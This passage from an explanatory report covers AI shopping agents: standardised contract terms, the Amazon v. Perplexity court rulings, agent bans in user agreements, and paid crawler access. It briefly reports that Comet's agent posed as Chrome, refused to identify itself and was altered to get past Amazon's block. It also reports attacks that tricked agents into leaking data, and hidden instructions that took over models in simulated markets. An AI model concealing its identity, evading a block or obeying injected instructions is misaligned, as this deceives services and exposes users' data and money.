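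The reply is weaker on unequal bargains. No sample agreement trades data for money, so an agent cannot accept tracking in exchange for $5 within MyTerms. But a service could advertise a $5 discount to anyone who chooses SD-BASE-ATP, and its customers might each accept for understandable reasons. Preventing that would require a limit on what people may sell or a minimum price, which a list of agreements does not provide.

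### Negotiating or selecting

Stern and Greenwood suggest that standardised terms could give the agent, the user and the other side a shared understanding of their rights and obligations. Selecting from a list also helps someone with a mediocre agent. Lawyers can study each agreement once, before anyone uses it. The agent doesn't need to haggle, so a stronger model on the other side is less of an advantage. If the agent uses ordinary software to compare the agreements' codes, the seller has no conversation in which to learn the user's limits or plant instructions for the agent.

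Choosing from a list gives a poorer fit than negotiating. A list cannot contain every price, and the number of complete agreements grows quickly with the number of terms. With eight kinds of access term and three options for each, a list would need 6,561 agreements (3^8) to cover every combination. The MyTerms list stays short because it covers one subject and puts the permissions in order. Parties who negotiate can also find exchanges that no list includes, such as a lower price in return for a longer contract. A customer with unusual needs may gain more from such an exchange than from a safe standard agreement.

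A middle course is to standardise individual clauses and bargain over the rest. LCP already lets a service publish the hash of its dispute clause, so an agent can check whether the clause matches a known text. The specification defines this hash only for dispute clauses, but the same method could cover liability, renewal and data use. The agent would not have to interpret a matching clause, and even a small change to the wording would make the match fail.

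This would also reduce the number of questions agents need to ask. In the earlier example of 40 clauses, each with a 5% chance of being unlisted, the agent had to consult the customer on 87% of agreements. If 35 of those clauses matched standard texts the customer had already approved, only the other five could prompt a question, and the figure would fall to 23%. Price and duration would remain negotiable. Both are numbers, so ordinary software can calculate the total and compare it with the customer's limit.

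## Amazon v. Perplexity and services that refuse a user's agent

Standard clauses and signed mandates help an agent only if the service will deal with it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can find and buy products through a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argues that the customer's permission is enough, while Amazon argues that the agent also needs permission from Amazon.

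### How the dispute began

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, traces the dispute to November 2024. Perplexity was then buying goods for its users through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which risked making returns difficult. It agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet browser operating in customers' accounts and presenting itself as Google's Chrome. Amazon's Conditions of Use, which its customers accept, require agents to identify themselves. Perplexity refused to identify Comet's agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

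Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse the label that Amazon wanted on its agent's requests. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the label would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer system without authorisation. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls Comet's visits a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

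### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Orders Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they collected |
| Mid-March | Ninth Circuit | Pauses the order before it takes effect |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Refuses Amazon's request to reconsider |

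The district judge, Maxine Chesney, found that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation and that customers' permission made no difference. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social-media accounts. Its users had let it into their Facebook accounts, but it kept accessing them after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case imagined someone who has a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe-deposit box, but who brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can still keep the visitor out, so the visitor needs permission from both the friend and the bank.

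In August the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers, without deciding whether it needed both permissions. Comet's agent takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The hacking law punishes a person who gains access, and the judges regarded the agent as a tool, so they concluded that the customer had gained access. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for customers to use such a browser.

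Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). This objection has some force, because Perplexity's servers choose the steps and a customer who asks for batteries may not know what the agent will click on. If Perplexity ran the same agent in a browser on its own servers, a court might reach the opposite result, though the customer would notice little difference. A software industry group that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing complained that companies could no longer tell when they are responsible for their agents, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

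The judges deliberately limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them, as McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users", so it may still be able to forbid agents by contract.

In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon might revive the hacking claim if it could prove that those servers had contacted its store directly, because the August ruling depended on the finding that they had not.

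### Amazon's case for choosing its visitors

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it expects to respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. By this argument, customers can choose who acts for them but cannot require a shop to deal with that representative.

Amazon's strongest practical argument is security. An agent in a customer's account can see past orders and spend money, and Kaba cites reports of attackers tricking Comet into handing over private data. Hidden instructions also took control of several models in the simulated markets that Bansal and colleagues built. If a shop can't tell an agent from a person, it can't watch for such attacks or check the agent's purchases more strictly.

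Amazon also bears some costs. The district court accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including staff time to build tools that block the agent. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Amazon also has to identify automated visits before it bills advertisers, so that they don't pay to show adverts to software.

These reasons make a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for letting services exclude all agents. Some of the models in Bansal and colleagues' tests resisted planted instructions almost completely, so a shop could admit agents that pass a security test. Amazon's treatment of Muse, an AI assistant from Facebook's owner Meta, suggests that the company wants broader control. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though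 Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse entirely, and it blocked the assistant on 20 September after Meta declined. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

Amazon also argues that agents serve its customers badly. For example, Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. This is a weak reason for Amazon to decide for its customers, because they can stop using the agent if they dislike the results. The argument has some merit, though, because participants in *Project Deal* who had the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

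### Perplexity's case for delegation

Perplexity bases its argument on the customer's freedom to delegate. Customers may enter their own accounts and buy what they like, and many already let a browser fill in their address and card number. The law firm ZwillGen reports that Perplexity compared its agent to this autofill feature. The comparison is imperfect because autofill doesn't choose the product. But a customer who asks a relative to place an order also leaves some of the choice to someone else.

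The other main argument concerns competition. Perplexity told the courts that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. An agent can go straight to the cheapest suitable item without looking at sponsored products. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, and *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote them. Online music shops had a similar motive in the 1990s when they blocked BargainFinder, the program that compared CD prices.

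The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF has also warned that a broad reading of the hacking law would let companies cut off price-comparison tools. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to such concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

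A commercial motive is a reason to doubt that security alone requires Amazon's complete ban. It does not make the ban unlawful, since businesses can usually choose whom they deal with, subject to competition law. Perplexity's position also has a weakness, because if a customer's permission were always enough, a shop would have to admit agents it knew to be unsafe and handle the resulting fraud and complaints.

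### When refusing an agent pays

An invented example shows when a shop gains by refusing agents. Suppose a store earns $5 on each order, plus $3 from advertising if the customer browses in person. An agent ignores the adverts, so the store earns only $5 from an order that an agent places. If the store blocks agents, a share *s* of those customers will shop there in person instead. With a sales margin *m* and advertising income *a*, blocking pays if

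*s* × (*m* + *a*) > *m*

Here the store gains by blocking if more than 62.5% of the customers come anyway. The table shows its average earnings on each order that an agent would have placed.

| Share who shop in person after a block | Store admits agents | Store blocks agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 62.5% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 90% | $5.00 | $7.20 |

A small shop with many rivals might lose half of these customers by refusing agents, so it would do better to admit agents. A dominant store might keep 90% of these customers, so it can earn more by refusing. Customers who have no alternative, and so most need a fair bargain, are therefore the least likely to be allowed to use an agent.

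Blocking can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. At 90%, the store would do as well by admitting agents for a fee of $2.20 an order as by blocking them. A customer willing to pay $4 to avoid the shopping would still be better off after paying that fee. But the agent cannot propose this deal if the store has already blocked it, and a store that bargains with no one can publish its terms and wait.

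Any bargaining then takes place between companies. In 2024, for example, Perplexity agreed to hold back its agents until it and Amazon had settled terms. These talks determine which shops an agent can enter, so customers who choose an agent may also be choosing where they can shop. The agent's supplier also has a reason to keep large stores happy. If it needs Amazon's consent, it might hesitate to build an agent that skips every advert or sends customers to cheaper rivals.

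### Customers who break the terms through their agents

When Muse users tried to shop at Amazon in September, they saw a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had accepted. The warning treats the agent's visit as a breach of the customer's contract. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning gives this some support, because the court protected Perplexity by identifying the customer as the person who enters the store. In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them.

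For an ordinary shopper, the more likely penalty is a blocked purchase or a closed account. Amazon would struggle to show that one order of batteries had caused it much loss. A firm that uses an agent to collect data faces a greater risk. hiQ Labs gathered information from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this was not unauthorised access under the hacking law. Ropes & Gray point out that the district court later found that hiQ had still breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

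Some services set the damages for a breach in advance. The terms that X, formerly Twitter, introduced in November 2024 prohibit scraping without its written consent. They also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms and views more than a million posts in 24 hours. If a court upheld the clause, a firm whose agent read three million posts in a day could owe $45,000, and X would not have to prove its actual loss.

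Other terms focus on purchases. eBay's February 2026 user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents" and other automated systems that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Like an approval prompt, this review protects the customer from a bad purchase, but it also keeps them from breaking the contract. A service could instead allow agents on the condition that the customer is responsible for everything they do. Using an agent would then not break the contract, but the customer would have fewer ways to get out of an unexpected purchase.

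When an agent opens an account with a service whose terms ban agents, it accepts the ban on its principal's behalf and violates it in the same step. If a court treats the agent as the principal's tool, the principal could be both bound by the contract and in breach of it from the start. The principal cannot solve this by giving the agent wider authority, because the missing permission has to come from the service.

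A careful agent would therefore look for a ban before it logs in or creates an account, and stop if it found one. Finding a ban is harder than checking a price, since the rule may appear far into a long document and be worded vaguely, with a phrase such as "automated means". The Agent Payments Protocol avoids much of this difficulty because a merchant that signs orders and checks mandates has already chosen to deal with agents, but it cannot make an unwilling merchant take part.

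Suppliers of agents may face contract claims too. Perplexity once had its own Amazon accounts, so Amazon could argue that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. Even a supplier that never accepted the terms may be liable if it knowingly causes its customers to break them. Goldman compares the dispute with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won against the software's maker on several legal theories, and Goldman suggests that Amazon might succeed on grounds other than hacking law.

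### Services that charge automated visitors

Some websites charge software for access instead of refusing it. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a trial of pay per crawl, a system for crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages. A website's owner can admit a particular crawler for free, block it, or charge it a flat price per request. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives the price and an error code that means "payment required". It can then repeat the request and agree to that price. It can also state its maximum in the first request, and it receives the page if the price is no higher. The system has no message for a counter-offer.

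Suppose a site charges $0.002 a page. An agent that reads five pages to answer a question pays one cent, and a company that copies ten million pages pays $20,000. The company would probably want a discount, and Cloudflare's system lets site owners exempt its crawler from the charge and negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

Publishers and technology companies released the first full version of Really Simple Licensing, a standard for website licences, in December 2025. It puts a website's licence in a file that crawlers can read without interpreting pages of legal prose. The licence may allow free use, require credit to the publisher, or set a fee for each crawl or each time an AI system uses the material in an answer. But a crawler can ignore the file, just as websites ignored Do Not Track, unless something else blocks it or a court enforces the licence. The standard's backers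 also set up an organisation to negotiate for many publishers at once, as royalty societies do for songwriters.

The largest buyers do negotiate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year to use its journalism in AI products. People negotiated that agreement, and both companies had enough at stake to justify the effort. For an agent that needs five pages, haggling would cost far more than the one cent it might save, so a posted price makes sense even when the site would accept less.

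These systems mainly sell permission to read or copy pages, which does not cover placing orders through a customer's account. A shop could still use a similar method to charge agents a fee for each purchase, such as the $2.20 in the invented example, but it would have to know which visitors were agents. Perplexity would not give Amazon that information while Amazon could use it to shut Comet out, so a shop offering paid entry would have to promise to admit agents that identify themselves and pay.
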